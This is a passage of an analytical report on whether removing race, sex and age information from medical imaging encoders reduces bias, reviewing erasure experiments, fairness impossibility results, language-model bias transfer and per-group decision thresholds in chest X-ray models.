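Models built on a cleaned encoder still need testing, because mathematicians have proved that no useful embedding can guarantee equal error rates for every head and every patient population. A supplier would save hospitals a lot of work if it could replace those tests by checking an encoder for bias once, cleaning it and certifying the result. The usual proposal is to remove information about race, sex and age from the embeddings, because a head cannot use information that the embedding lacks. Removal has narrowed some gaps in chest X-ray models, but it can also create new ones.

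### Race in images that look alike to radiologists

The proposal became more pressing after Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues reported in *Reading Race* (2021; journal version Gichoya et al., 2022) that ordinary neural networks can recognise a patient's race from medical images. Radiologists know of no reliable sign of race in these images. Yet on chest X-rays from three US collections, the networks identified patients who described themselves as Black with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99, and they did almost as well on images from hospitals they had not trained on. The AUROC was 0.96 for chest CT, 0.92 for X-rays of the neck, 0.91 for X-rays of the hand and 0.84 for mammograms.

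The researchers found no simple explanation for the models' ability to predict race from images. The AUROC for predicting race was at most 0.55 from body mass index alone, 0.54 from breast density and at most 0.61 from the patient's diagnoses. Removing information about bone density from the chest X-rays left the AUROC at 0.94 or higher. The signal seemed to come from every region of the image, so cropping out one part would not remove it.

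In one of their experiments, they trained a network only to detect disease, froze it and fitted a new final layer to predict race. The new layer reached an AUROC of 0.86, although the original network had not been trained to predict race. Foundation models carry such information too. *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (2024) predicted sex and age very accurately from the embeddings of a self-supervised CT encoder. Its results for race were less clear, but 94% of the patients were White.

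Banerjee and colleagues write that the ability to predict race "is itself not the issue of importance". They worry that a model could use race to misclassify Black patients and that a radiologist looking at the same image would be unable to tell. Comparing error rates by race would reveal this fault, so their finding is a reason to test finished models, whether or not one favors removing race information from the base model.

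### Remove the information or keep it?

Some researchers treat attribute encoding as a warning sign. It was one of the concerns that led Glocker and colleagues to study Google's chest X-ray encoder, and Yang and colleagues suggested that it might explain why CheXzero underdiagnosed some groups. The obvious remedy is to remove the information, and *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023) proposes doing this to finished chest X-ray embeddings. Orthogonalisation means regressing the embeddings on the patients' attributes and subtracting the part that the attributes predict, as He, Li and colleagues explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026). A supplier could also remove the information earlier, for example by deleting demographic words from the radiology reports used in pretraining.

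Weng and colleagues argue instead that a general-purpose embedding should ideally contain as much information as the original data, because removing information can make the finished system inaccurate, or leave it biased but seemingly neutral. Most of them worked at Google, which would have to clean its own encoders if cleaning were expected. Their argument therefore needs close examination, but it has considerable merit.

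A head does not necessarily use everything in an embedding. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what an embedding contains and what a head uses. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for the amount of fluid around the lungs and one for the patient's sex. Anyone could read the patient's sex from this embedding, but a head that gives the first number a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0 ignores it, so deleting the second number would not change the head's predictions.

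Real embeddings do not store attributes so neatly, and removing one tends to remove other useful information too. In Keeling's stroke example, the same blood sugar reading signals more risk in women over 55 than in younger women. A head without information about age must give the reading the same weight for everyone.

Whether extra information helps or harms also depends on the aims of the developer who builds the head. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) argue in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that more information can only increase a malicious developer's opportunities to discriminate. But it can also only increase the number of suitable heads for a developer who wants a fair and accurate one, because every head that was possible before remains possible.

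Most developers just want the most accurate model, and Lechner and colleagues prove that deleting one feature can make that model fairer or less fair, depending on which other features remain. They give an example with 12 people and a feature unrelated to either group membership or the correct label. Adding the feature to one set of features raised their measure of unfairness from 0 to 1/3, while adding it to another set lowered the measure from 1/6 to 0.

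Weng and colleagues' advice therefore suits a developer who tests for gaps and acts on the results. It does not protect patients if the developer does neither, so a supplier who follows the advice has even more reason to insist on downstream testing.

### What perfect removal would guarantee

Suppose a supplier succeeded completely, so that embeddings had exactly the same distribution in groups A and B. Any head with a single threshold would then flag the two groups at equal rates:

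P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B)

This follows because the decision depends only on the embedding, as Parikh, Petersen and colleagues show in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*. But equal flagging does not mean equal errors. In a hypothetical example, the embedding Z is a single number that equals 1 for half the patients in each group and 0 for the rest. For one disease, the patients with Z = 1 are the ill ones in both groups. For another, the ill patients have Z = 1 in group A but Z = 0 in group B. A head that flags everyone with Z = 1 gives these results:

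| | First disease, group A | First disease, group B | Second disease, group A | Second disease, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| FPR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The embedding and the head are identical for both diseases. A supplier who checked only the first disease would have found no errors in either group. For the second disease, flagging patients with Z = 0 instead would move all the errors to group A, and only flagging everyone or no one would equalise sensitivity. If the embedding had also kept the patient's group, a head could have flagged patients with Z = 1 in group A and Z = 0 in group B without making any errors.

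Real diseases seldom reverse their signs like this, but it is enough for a disease to be more common in one group. Parikh and colleagues use a known result about any model that flags two groups at equal rates:

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |prevalence in A − prevalence in B|

If a disease affects 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones, a head that flags 20% of each group misses at least 10 of the 30 ill patients among every 100 older people and raises at least 10 false alarms among every 100 younger people. Its sensitivity is at most 67% for the older patients but could be 100% for the younger. Flagging 30% of each group could catch every older patient with the disease, but would raise at least 20 false alarms per 100 younger people.

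The guarantee of equal flagging also holds only while the population stays the same. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any model that flags some people and not others, there is a population in which the two groups' flagging rates differ by more than 0.9, made up of flagged people from one group and unflagged people from the other. No clinic has such patients, but smaller shifts can also produce a difference. Parikh and colleagues removed group information from a model using data in which the outcome was equally common in both groups. When they tested the model on data with increasingly unequal outcome rates, the difference in flagging rates grew from 0.02 to 0.19.

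Lechner and colleagues' main theorem concerns an embedding used to predict two different conditions in the same population, when at least one of the conditions is more common in one group. No such embedding can both allow perfect prediction of each condition and guarantee equal sensitivity and FPR across groups for every head built on it. If the embedding allows a perfect pneumonia head and a perfect head for enlarged hearts, someone could use the pneumonia head to look for enlarged hearts, or the reverse, and the proof shows that at least one of these misuses must produce unequal error rates.

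No sensible developer would use a pneumonia head that way, so the theorem has limited practical implications. A perfect head used for its own disease makes no errors, so its error rates don't differ between groups. The theorem rules out a blanket guarantee of fairness but still allows individual models to be fair. It even lends some support to Weng and colleagues, since an embedding with more information may allow more accurate heads. But real heads make errors, and the mathematics does not ensure that those errors fall equally on all groups.

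*Fair Representation* (2021) shows in theory that a suitable representation can satisfy seven measures of group fairness, either exactly or, if the measures conflict with one another, approximately. In medicine they usually conflict, because few diseases are equally common at all ages and in both sexes.

### Cleaning for one disease at a time

A supplier could match the embeddings of patients with a given disease across groups and, separately, those of patients without it, which is a narrower aim than making all embeddings look alike across groups. Parikh and colleagues show that every head for that disease would then have equal sensitivity and equal FPR across groups. This would hold even if the disease became more common in one group, as long as patients with the disease and patients without it in each group kept producing the same range of embeddings as before. In principle, this is the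 closest a supplier could come to making a later test of error rates unnecessary.

The supplier would need to know the diagnosis, however, and would have to repeat the work for every disease. One general-purpose embedding cannot serve both aims at once, as He and colleagues prove for linear methods. Suppose the average embedding of ill patients is the same in groups A and B, and so is the average for healthy patients. The overall averages then differ by

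average in A − average in B = (prevalence in A − prevalence in B) × (average if ill − average if healthy)

For the overall averages to be equal too, the disease must be equally common in both groups, or ill and healthy patients must have the same average embedding. In the second case, the embedding has lost the difference that a linear head needs to detect the disease.

He et al. demonstrated the problem on hospital chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a drainage tube. They used LEACE, a standard method that changes embeddings as little as possible while making the averages equal for patients with and without a tube. This removed some of the signal for collapsed lung, but among patients with the same diagnosis, the embeddings still showed who had a tube. A version of the method applied within each diagnosis restored most of the lost accuracy and revealed little more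 about the tube. They were studying privacy, and a tube is not a demographic attribute, but the same equation applies to sex or age group.

Matching the groups' embeddings within a diagnosis can also hide medically important differences. If one group tends to reach hospital with more advanced disease, matching ill patients across the groups would force severe cases in one group to share embeddings with milder cases in the other. Parikh and colleagues point out that the same embedding would then mean a different severity depending on the patient's group.

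A fix designed for one label may not suit another. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) trained representations to be fair using one label, then used them to predict others. The representations did much worse on tasks only weakly related to the original label. On a health dataset, differences in flagging rates could be larger than with a representation that had no fairness training.

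Even if a supplier matched the embeddings for pneumonia, a hospital couldn't rely on this unless the embeddings of ill and healthy patients in each group had the same range at the hospital as in the supplier's data. Schrouff and colleagues found that a similar condition failed when their skin model moved from the United States to Colombia. To check this condition, the hospital would need local patients whose diagnoses and groups it knew, and it could use those same patients to measure the finished model's error rates directly.

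### What happened when researchers removed the information

The best evidence for removal comes from Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. They applied LEACE to the embeddings of Stanford chest X-rays from two frozen encoders, erasing sex, race and age together. They then trained small neural networks as heads and measured underdiagnosis. The table gives the gap between each group and the largest group for that attribute, averaged over three runs:

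| Group | BiomedCLIP, before and after | RAD-DINO, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167, 0.054 | 0.136, 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086, 0.035 | 0.069, 0.051 |
| Black patients | 0.095, 0.044 | 0.106, 0.096 |

This is a real improvement for patients under 40, and it lowered average AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. A developer whose model has a large age gap has good reason to try it. But the same procedure removed about two-thirds of that gap with BiomedCLIP and only a quarter with RAD-DINO, and nobody could have predicted this without training and testing the heads. The change in the racial gap with BiomedCLIP could be due to chance.

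Erasure also put the oldest patients at a disadvantage. With BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for people aged 80 and over was 2.7 percentage points below that of the largest age group before erasure and 3.5 points above it afterwards. A supplier who checked only the under-40s would have missed this change.

LEACE removes the information that a linear model can detect, but a small neural network could still identify sex from RAD-DINO's erased embeddings with an AUROC of 0.994. Askari and Golnari also included the test patients when they fitted the erasure, so a hospital might see less benefit for new patients. They used the erasure to study the effect of removal and do not present it as a finished product.

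Parikh and colleagues tried a different removal method on Stanford X-rays, with models for an enlarged heart and for oedema, which is fluid in the lungs. They first discarded half the women who had each condition to make it less common among women. These are the results for oedema:

| | Ordinary training | Sex information reduced | Sex information reduced within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
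| AUROC for predicting sex | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| AUROC for oedema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gap in error rates | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gap in positive predictive value | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Gap in calibration | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

For oedema, reducing the sex information halved the gap in error rates between women and men but doubled the gap in positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who really have the condition. The calibration gap grew from 1 percentage point to 10. The pattern for enlarged hearts was similar. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how the clinic uses the model. If doctors act only on the flag, the error rates may matter most, but if they use the predicted risk to choose between treatments, the loss of calibration could do more harm.

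The removal was only partial, so the smaller gap in error rates does not contradict the theory. Parikh and colleagues came closer to removing all the group information on five non-medical datasets, on subjects such as income, crime and credit. The gap in error rates then grew in four of the five, in one case from 0.05 to 0.31, and AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.19. Parikh and colleagues suggest that ordinary training often encodes more demographic information than a task needs, and that removing the excess can help. How much is excess depends on the task, which a supplier of a general-purpose encoder does not know.

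Removing attribute information may help more when a model is used on patients who differ from those it was trained on. In Yang and colleagues' study of 3,456 chest X-ray models, those with weaker attribute encoding had smaller fairness gaps on average at new hospitals. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove that fair representation learning has fundamental limits when the new patients come from the same distribution as the training patients. They also tested these methods on several kinds of medical data under distribution shift. They doubt that the methods should be used where accuracy matters, and recommend that developers study the particular biases in their own datasets.

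### Does weak encoding predict a small gap?

Even if cleaning is unreliable, a supplier might measure attribute encoding and use the result as a safety rating. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (August 2026). They kept RAD-DINO frozen and trained three adapters, which are small parts between the encoder and the final prediction. The adapters were trained to recognise eight findings on 332,249 X-rays from MIMIC, a Boston collection.

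The simplest version had only a linear head on RAD-DINO's final 768-number summary of the image. The next added a small neural network with about 600,000 parameters. The largest, attention pooling, had about 38 million parameters and combined details from four of the encoder's layers. To compare groups fairly, the researchers resampled the test images so that all groups had the same size and disease rates.

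| | Linear head | Small network | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for pneumonia | 0.791 | 0.812 | 0.855 |
| AUROC for pleural effusion | 0.908 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| AUROC for identifying Black patients | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.946 |

How strongly an adapter encoded race was not a reliable warning sign of racial gaps. Attention pooling was the most accurate adapter on all eight findings and encoded race most strongly, but its racial gaps were smaller than the linear head's for lung lesions and consistently larger for pneumonia. The small network encoded race much more weakly than the linear head, yet the two had similar patterns of gaps. Only the gaps between X-rays taken from different angles shrank fairly steadily as the adapters became more complex.

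Gupta and colleagues then changed which layers attention pooling drew on. The early layers encoded race most weakly, with an AUROC of 0.880 for identifying Black patients, compared with 0.951 for the late layers. They nevertheless report the largest subgroup gaps with the early layers, although a mixture of layers spaced evenly through the encoder also produced large gaps. A supplier who chose the early layers because they encoded less about race would have had a model that was less accurate for most findings and no fairer.

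An AUROC of 0.88 still means that the early layers contain a lot of information about race, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they contained almost none. It also used only one encoder and one hospital's patients, and measured gaps only by AUROC. But it tested the safety rating directly, and the rating failed. Because the encoder was the same throughout, the experiment shows that a supplier's fairness results for one adapter may not hold for another.

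### The same question in language models

In language model research, the bias transfer hypothesis is the idea that bias passes from a base model to its downstream models. If it were true in its strong form, cleaning the base model would efficiently protect everyone who builds on it. Steed, Panda and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2022 on two tasks, predicting people's occupations from online biographies and detecting toxic comments. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, ran similar experiments on the same tasks and report that their results mostly agree with the earlier ones.

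Baksi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on more than 400,000 biographies and almost 130,000 comments. For the biographies, they measured bias by comparing how often the model recognised an occupation, such as surgeon, when the text used "she" and when it used "he". They then added random noise to the base model's parameters or skipped pretraining altogether, and the pattern of bias in the fine-tuned models hardly changed. In a regression, bias in the fine-tuning data explained more of the fine-tuned models' bias than bias in the base model did, for both tasks.

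The wording of the local data mattered more than the number of women and men in it. The bias stayed the same when the researchers used equal numbers of "she" and "he" biographies for each occupation, but it fell for every occupation when they deleted the 75 words most closely associated with these pronouns.

But the base model still mattered. Fine-tuned BERT classed a comment consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic. Deleting such identity terms from the comments used to fine-tune the pretrained model did not reduce the bias, and Baksi and colleagues suspect that BERT had already learned the association from the web. Bias could also matter more in a frozen medical encoder than in these experiments, which relied on fine-tuning.

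Evidence also suggests that cleaning can carry over to later models. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), researchers fine-tuned a language model to reduce known biases, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it again for another task without further correction. The earlier correction reduced bias in the later models. The tasks, such as hate speech detection and occupation prediction, had known sources of bias. Suppliers therefore have a reason to correct known faults, but a hospital with a different task would still have to check whether the correction had lasted.

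Some medical systems rely on a prompt instead of a head. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published quiz cases, each in eight versions that differed only in the patient's stated race and sex. The models received the cases once with written descriptions of the images and once with the images themselves. A basic prompt produced 10 statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups. Asking the model to repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile its answers produced 4, and asking it to think step by step produced none. Overall accuracy was about the same with all three prompts.

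Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting may reduce bias, but the evidence is weak. They made 288 comparisons without adjusting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about 14 significant results, and they found 14. Each prompt accounted for 96 comparisons, so chance would produce about 5 false positives per prompt. Because many comparisons shared the same patients, false positives are more likely to cluster, and the difference between 10 and 0 significant results could be partly or wholly luck.

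The study does not show that these models are biased, or that one prompt makes them fairer. Yang and colleagues' prompt experiment with CheXzero is a better reason to retest a model after changing its prompt.

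## Why do groups differ at the decision threshold when the model ranks them equally well?

Many of the gaps described so far are differences in sensitivity or FPR, which depend on the decision threshold as well as on the encoder and the head. A model can rank patients equally well within two groups but give one group higher scores, for ill and healthy patients alike. If both groups share a threshold, the higher-scoring group can then have higher sensitivity and a higher FPR. The racial gaps in chest X-ray models seem to be mostly of this kind. Using a separate threshold for each group can remove such a gap without retraining, but whether that makes the model fairer depends on what a given score means in each group.

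### One threshold, two sets of scores

In an invented example, a model scores X-rays for pneumonia. In group A, patients without pneumonia have an average score of 0 and patients with it have an average of 1.5. In group B, the averages are 0.3 and 1.8. All four sets of scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Ill and healthy patients are 1.5 apart in both groups, and the AUROC depends only on that distance:

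AUROC = Φ(1.5 / √2) = 0.856

Each group's error rates depend on where the threshold t falls relative to that group's scores. The FPR is 1 − Φ(t − average score without pneumonia), and the sensitivity is 1 − Φ(t − average score with pneumonia), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Threshold | FPR, group A | FPR, group B | Sensitivity, group A | Sensitivity, group B |
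|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both | 0.500 | 0.618 | 0.933 | 0.964 |
| 1.0 for both | 0.159 | 0.242 | 0.691 | 0.788 |
| 2.0 for both | 0.023 | 0.045 | 0.309 | 0.421 |
| 1.0 for A, 1.3 for B | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.691 | 0.691 |

At a shared threshold of 1.0, the model raises 83 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy patients in group B, but it misses 97 more cases per 1,000 ill patients in group A. Group B would therefore appear disadvantaged in a report that gave only the FPR, and group A would in one that gave only the sensitivity. The size of each gap also changes with the threshold. At 0, the groups differ mainly in false alarms, and at 2.0 mainly in missed cases.

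### How common is this in real models?

Lotfinia and colleagues looked for the pattern in 133 models built on 13 public encoders, using 702,206 images from ten public datasets. Each model was a logistic regression head on a frozen encoder. They paired nine of the encoders with each of 13 chest X-ray findings, which produced 117 models. Of the other 16 models, eight detected skin cancer and eight detected glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. The researchers gave each model one threshold, set to flag 80% of the positive images in a validation set. They then compared the groups with the highest and lowest values of each measure, using a statistical test that allows for gaps due to chance.

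These are the results for race within the two hospitals whose data record it, in Boston (MIMIC) and at Stanford (CheXpert):

| | MIMIC | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant gap in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant gap in sensitivity | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant gap in FPR | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median FPR gap (expected by chance) | 0.118 (0.038) | 0.059 (0.029) |
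| Median AUROC gap (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |

In Boston, the typical model raised 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding in one racial group than in another. At Stanford, it raised 6 more. Differences in age and X-ray angle did not account for most of the gaps. When the researchers compared only patients in the same hospital and age band whose X-rays were taken from the same angle, 88 of the 117 models still had a significant racial gap in false positive rate.

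With the two hospitals' data combined, the AUROC gap was significant in 40 models, and the median FPR gap rose to 21 per 100. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian ones from Stanford, so the combined gaps partly reflect differences between the hospitals. A developer who tests on pooled data could look for a better encoder to fix a ranking problem that doesn't exist at either hospital.

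Groups with a low FPR often had low sensitivity too. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model raised false alarms on 13 of 100 X-rays without the finding for Hispanic patients, compared with 28 for White patients. But it detected the finding in only 50 of 100 positive X-rays for Hispanic patients, compared with 70 for White patients. In 60 of the 117 models, the racial group with the lowest FPR in Boston also had the lowest sensitivity, about twice as many as expected if the two were unrelated. The link was weaker at Stanford, where this happened in 48 models, compared with an expected 39.

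The results for sex were similar to those for race. Of five chest X-ray datasets, only the Spanish one had any significant AUROC gaps between women and men, in 8 of 54 models, and seven of those eight models detected an enlarged heart. Between age groups, however, the AUROC gap within hospitals was significant in 64 of the 117 models, and the FPR gap in 116. Changing the threshold cannot close the AUROC gap, because the model is worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones in some age groups.

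### What the null result can support

The models may have ranked some races less well than others even though no AUROC gap was significant, and gaps too small to be significant could still matter to patients. In a typical Boston comparison, the gap had to exceed 0.082 to count as significant, even before correction for the number of tests. At Stanford, it had to exceed 0.065.

Lotfinia and colleagues also checked their test by adding random noise to one group's scores. The test detected the resulting AUROC gap 64% of the time when the gap was typically 0.078, but only 25% of the time when it was typically 0.042.

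The sensitivity results are another reason for caution. If one group's scores are higher on X-rays both with and without a finding, its sensitivity must be higher too, yet no racial gap in sensitivity was significant at either hospital. The most likely reason is that few X-rays show any given finding, which makes estimates of sensitivity imprecise. AUROC depends on the same few positive X-rays, whereas FPR depends on the many negative ones, so part of the contrast between them may come from the difference in sample size. The sizes of the gaps are therefore more informative than the counts of significant results. At Stanford, the median AUROC gap was almost exactly what chance would produce, while the FPR gap was twice that. In Boston, the AUROC gap was somewhat larger than chance would produce, so a modest difference in ranking may exist there.

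The skin and eye results are less conclusive. None of those models had a significant gap by skin type, race or ethnicity in any measure, but the test data included only 689 images of skin types V and VI and 104 Hispanic eye patients. A significant FPR gap also doesn't identify its cause, since one group may have more of another disease that resembles the finding, or its labels may be wrong more often.

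### Earlier reports of unequal ranking

Some earlier findings fit this account well. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) reported a difference in error rates at a threshold, with models wrongly declaring ill patients healthy more often when the patients were Black, female or young. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the groups also differed in ways that could produce the result. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), such disparities tend to disappear once researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases. Lotfinia and colleagues held age constant but not the mix of diseases, which therefore remains a possible cause of the gaps they found.

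Other studies reported gaps in AUROC itself, and Lotfinia and colleagues reanalysed nine published studies to see how many of those gaps exceeded chance. Of 34 AUROC differences, one was significant by one method and none by a more cautious one. By contrast, 36 of 49 differences in sensitivity or FPR were significant. Some of the AUROC differences were still large. On DDI, the collection of biopsied skin lesions, three models had gaps of 0.09 to 0.15 between light and dark skin, when chance would produce about 0.05. With only 48 malignant lesions on dark skin, the dataset was too small to show whether those gaps were real.

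The nine studies do not include Glocker and colleagues' test of Google's chest X-ray encoder, where AUROC gaps were larger than with a conventional network. Ranking gaps by age also have firmer support, from Zhou and colleagues' retinal models and from the CT models that were close to guessing in younger patients. An evaluator therefore needs to check for gaps both in ranking and at the threshold. *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) reports both in a model that predicts cardiovascular risk from Jordanian health records. The model's AUROC was 0.854 for women and 0.757 for men. At the shared threshold, it detected 90% of the men at risk but also flagged 51% of the men not at risk. For women, the figures were 76% and 20%. A higher threshold for men would cause fewer false alarms but miss more of the men at risk.

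### Equal error rates or equal risk?

Moving group B's threshold from 1.0 to 1.3 in the invented example makes both error rates equal. Whether it treats patients more fairly depends on how common pneumonia is in each group, which the error rates do not reveal:

| | Pneumonia in 20% of both groups | Pneumonia in 20% of A and 28% of B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at a score of 1.0, group A | 27% | 27% |
| Risk at a score of 1.0, group B | 19% | 27% |
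| Risk at a score of 1.3, group B | 27% | 36% |

If pneumonia is equally common in both groups, the shared threshold is inconsistent because it flags patients in group B from a risk of 19% but patients in group A only from 27%. A threshold of 1.3 for group B corrects both this and the error rates. If pneumonia is more common in group B, a score of 1.0 already means the same risk in both groups. Raising group B's threshold would then leave its patients with risks of 27% to 36% unflagged, while patients in group A with the same risks would be flagged.

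Several writers object to equalising error rates on these grounds. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that "false positive rate equality does not track anything about fairness". If scores are calibrated and the condition is more common in one group, a single threshold will give that group a higher FPR, and the only way to equalise the rates is to treat equally risky people differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that decision-makers should usually treat people of similar risk alike, and that forcing error rates to match can harm members of every group. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies the idea to chemotherapy. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as treating someone without cancer, the best policy is to treat everyone whose risk exceeds 20%, regardless of group.

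If the groups really differ in health and the test data represent the patients accurately, a model that predicts as well as possible for each group will be calibrated in each, but its sensitivity and FPR will usually differ between groups (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*). An FPR gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of unfairness by itself.

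These arguments for a shared threshold are convincing when a score means the same risk in every group, but not when it means different risks, as in the middle column above. Lotfinia and colleagues trained their heads with extra weight on the rarer outcome, so the scores were not true probabilities, and they did not test calibration by group. A hospital therefore cannot learn from their study which column describes its patients. It can find out by checking what share of patients with scores near the threshold have the disease in each group. If the shares are similar, the hospital has good reason to keep one threshold. If they differ, it can recalibrate the scores for each group and apply one risk threshold to everyone, which amounts to using different thresholds for the original scores.

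But even a well-calibrated model can misjudge a group if its labels are biased. The care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was well calibrated on cost but underestimated how ill Black patients were. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), which used breast density in mammograms as a test case, warns that choosing a threshold on biased labels could also substantially change performance for one or all groups.

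### Separate thresholds in practice

In the standard method, from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), the developer keeps the model as it is and chooses a threshold for each group that gives the same sensitivity or the same FPR. Matching both at once worked in the invented example only because the two groups' score distributions had the same shape. Otherwise, the method may need to flag some patients at random when their scores fall between two thresholds, which few doctors would want to explain to a patient. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) points out that individuals in one group may then have no access to the odds available to people in another.

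Separate thresholds are less controversial for age. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025) reports that new thresholds improved a commercial adult X-ray tool's performance on children, especially younger ones. There is also evidence that adjusting thresholds is a better first step than retraining. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a comparison on clinical prediction models in which building fairness goals into training typically brought patients no greater net benefit than adjusting thresholds.

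The method requires a record of each patient's group, which many hospitals do not keep. The Jordanian researchers could check their model only by sex, because the records did not include ethnicity. The method also requires enough ill patients in each group. If a hospital sets a threshold to reach 80% sensitivity using 50 ill patients from one group, the true sensitivity in that group could be between about 69% and 91%. An adjustment based on so few patients might widen the gap between groups.

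When an institution buys a model and can change only how it uses the scores, its adjustments may not make the results fairer. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six such adjustments on 168,550 student records from a Canadian college, where a model predicts who will drop out. The adjustments moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two favoured groups that were already advantaged, because the researchers' implementations used group size to decide who was disadvantaged. Small, marginalised groups remained poorly served. The study covered only one college and simulated the restrictions, but a hospital that adjusts a purchased model has a similarly limited choice of tools.

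### Objections to using race

Thresholds based on race raise further objections. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), in discussing separate models for each group, notes that racial categories are neither clear-cut nor mutually exclusive. Treating them as fixed can also suggest that a disparity is biological when its causes are social. Medicine has made this mistake before, with formulas that adjusted kidney function for race. These formulas estimated higher function for Black patients, which could delay their diagnosis and treatment, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help improve racial disparities in healthcare?*.

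One reply is that a threshold adjustment doesn't have to assume anything about biology. It corrects the scores of one model at one hospital, and staff can drop it when a new model no longer needs it. Ignoring group membership can also be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of criminal risk scores that ignore sex and so overestimate women's chance of reoffending. But with a race-based threshold in a clinic, two patients with identical X-rays could still receive different advice because they were registered as different races.

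US law also complicates setting a different threshold for each race. A federal rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* bars health providers from discriminating by race, sex or age through such tools, and requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs. Choosing a threshold by race makes race an input. In July 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also announced that it was ending liability under Title VI, a civil rights law, for practices that have unequal effects without discriminatory intent. A cautious hospital might therefore see more legal risk under Title VI in deliberately setting thresholds by race than in keeping a single threshold that unintentionally produces unequal error rates. Neither rule prevents the hospital from measuring error rates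 by race.

### Thresholds by X-ray view

Some hospitals could avoid these objections by adjusting for a feature of the image that differs between groups, such as the angle of the X-ray. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026) analyzed 112,104 X-rays and found that several common abnormalities were more frequent on images taken from the front than on those taken from behind, in both sexes and across age groups. The sickest patients are usually X-rayed from the front. If one racial group has more X-rays of one type, a difference between the views will also appear as a difference between racial groups.

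Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, chose a separate threshold for each view and ignored race. Lotfinia and colleagues list the resulting gaps between three racial groups on Boston X-rays, for models that detect any abnormal finding:

| Model trained on | Sensitivity gap: one threshold, one per view | FPR gap: one threshold, one per view |
|---|---|---|
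| MIMIC | 0.077, 0.042 | 0.092, 0.079 |
| CheXpert | 0.075, 0.054 | 0.109, 0.105 |

The adjustment nearly halved the sensitivity gap for the model trained in Boston and reduced it by more than a quarter for the one trained at Stanford, but it reduced the gap in false positive rates much less. This is a worthwhile gain for a change that needs no racial data, only the view, which is normally recorded with the image. Much of the problem remains, as expected from Lotfinia and colleagues' finding that most racial gaps in false positive rates persist among X-rays taken from the same angle.

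### Why an audit of the encoder misses the gap

A supplier who audits an encoder has neither the head nor the threshold. For a linear head with weights w, the difference between two groups' average scores among patients without a disease is

difference in average score = w · (average embedding in B − average embedding in A)

The supplier can measure the term in brackets, but the developer sets w later, separately for each disease. The same encoder can therefore produce a large difference between groups for pneumonia and none for fractures. The clinic's threshold then determines how many extra false alarms or missed cases result.

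If the supplier fitted a trial head and compared AUROCs, both groups in the invented example would score 0.856 and the encoder would pass. Measuring attribute encoding would not help much either. Among patients without pneumonia, the scores would distinguish the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.58, yet that small difference is enough to produce gaps of 8 points in FPR and 10 in sensitivity.

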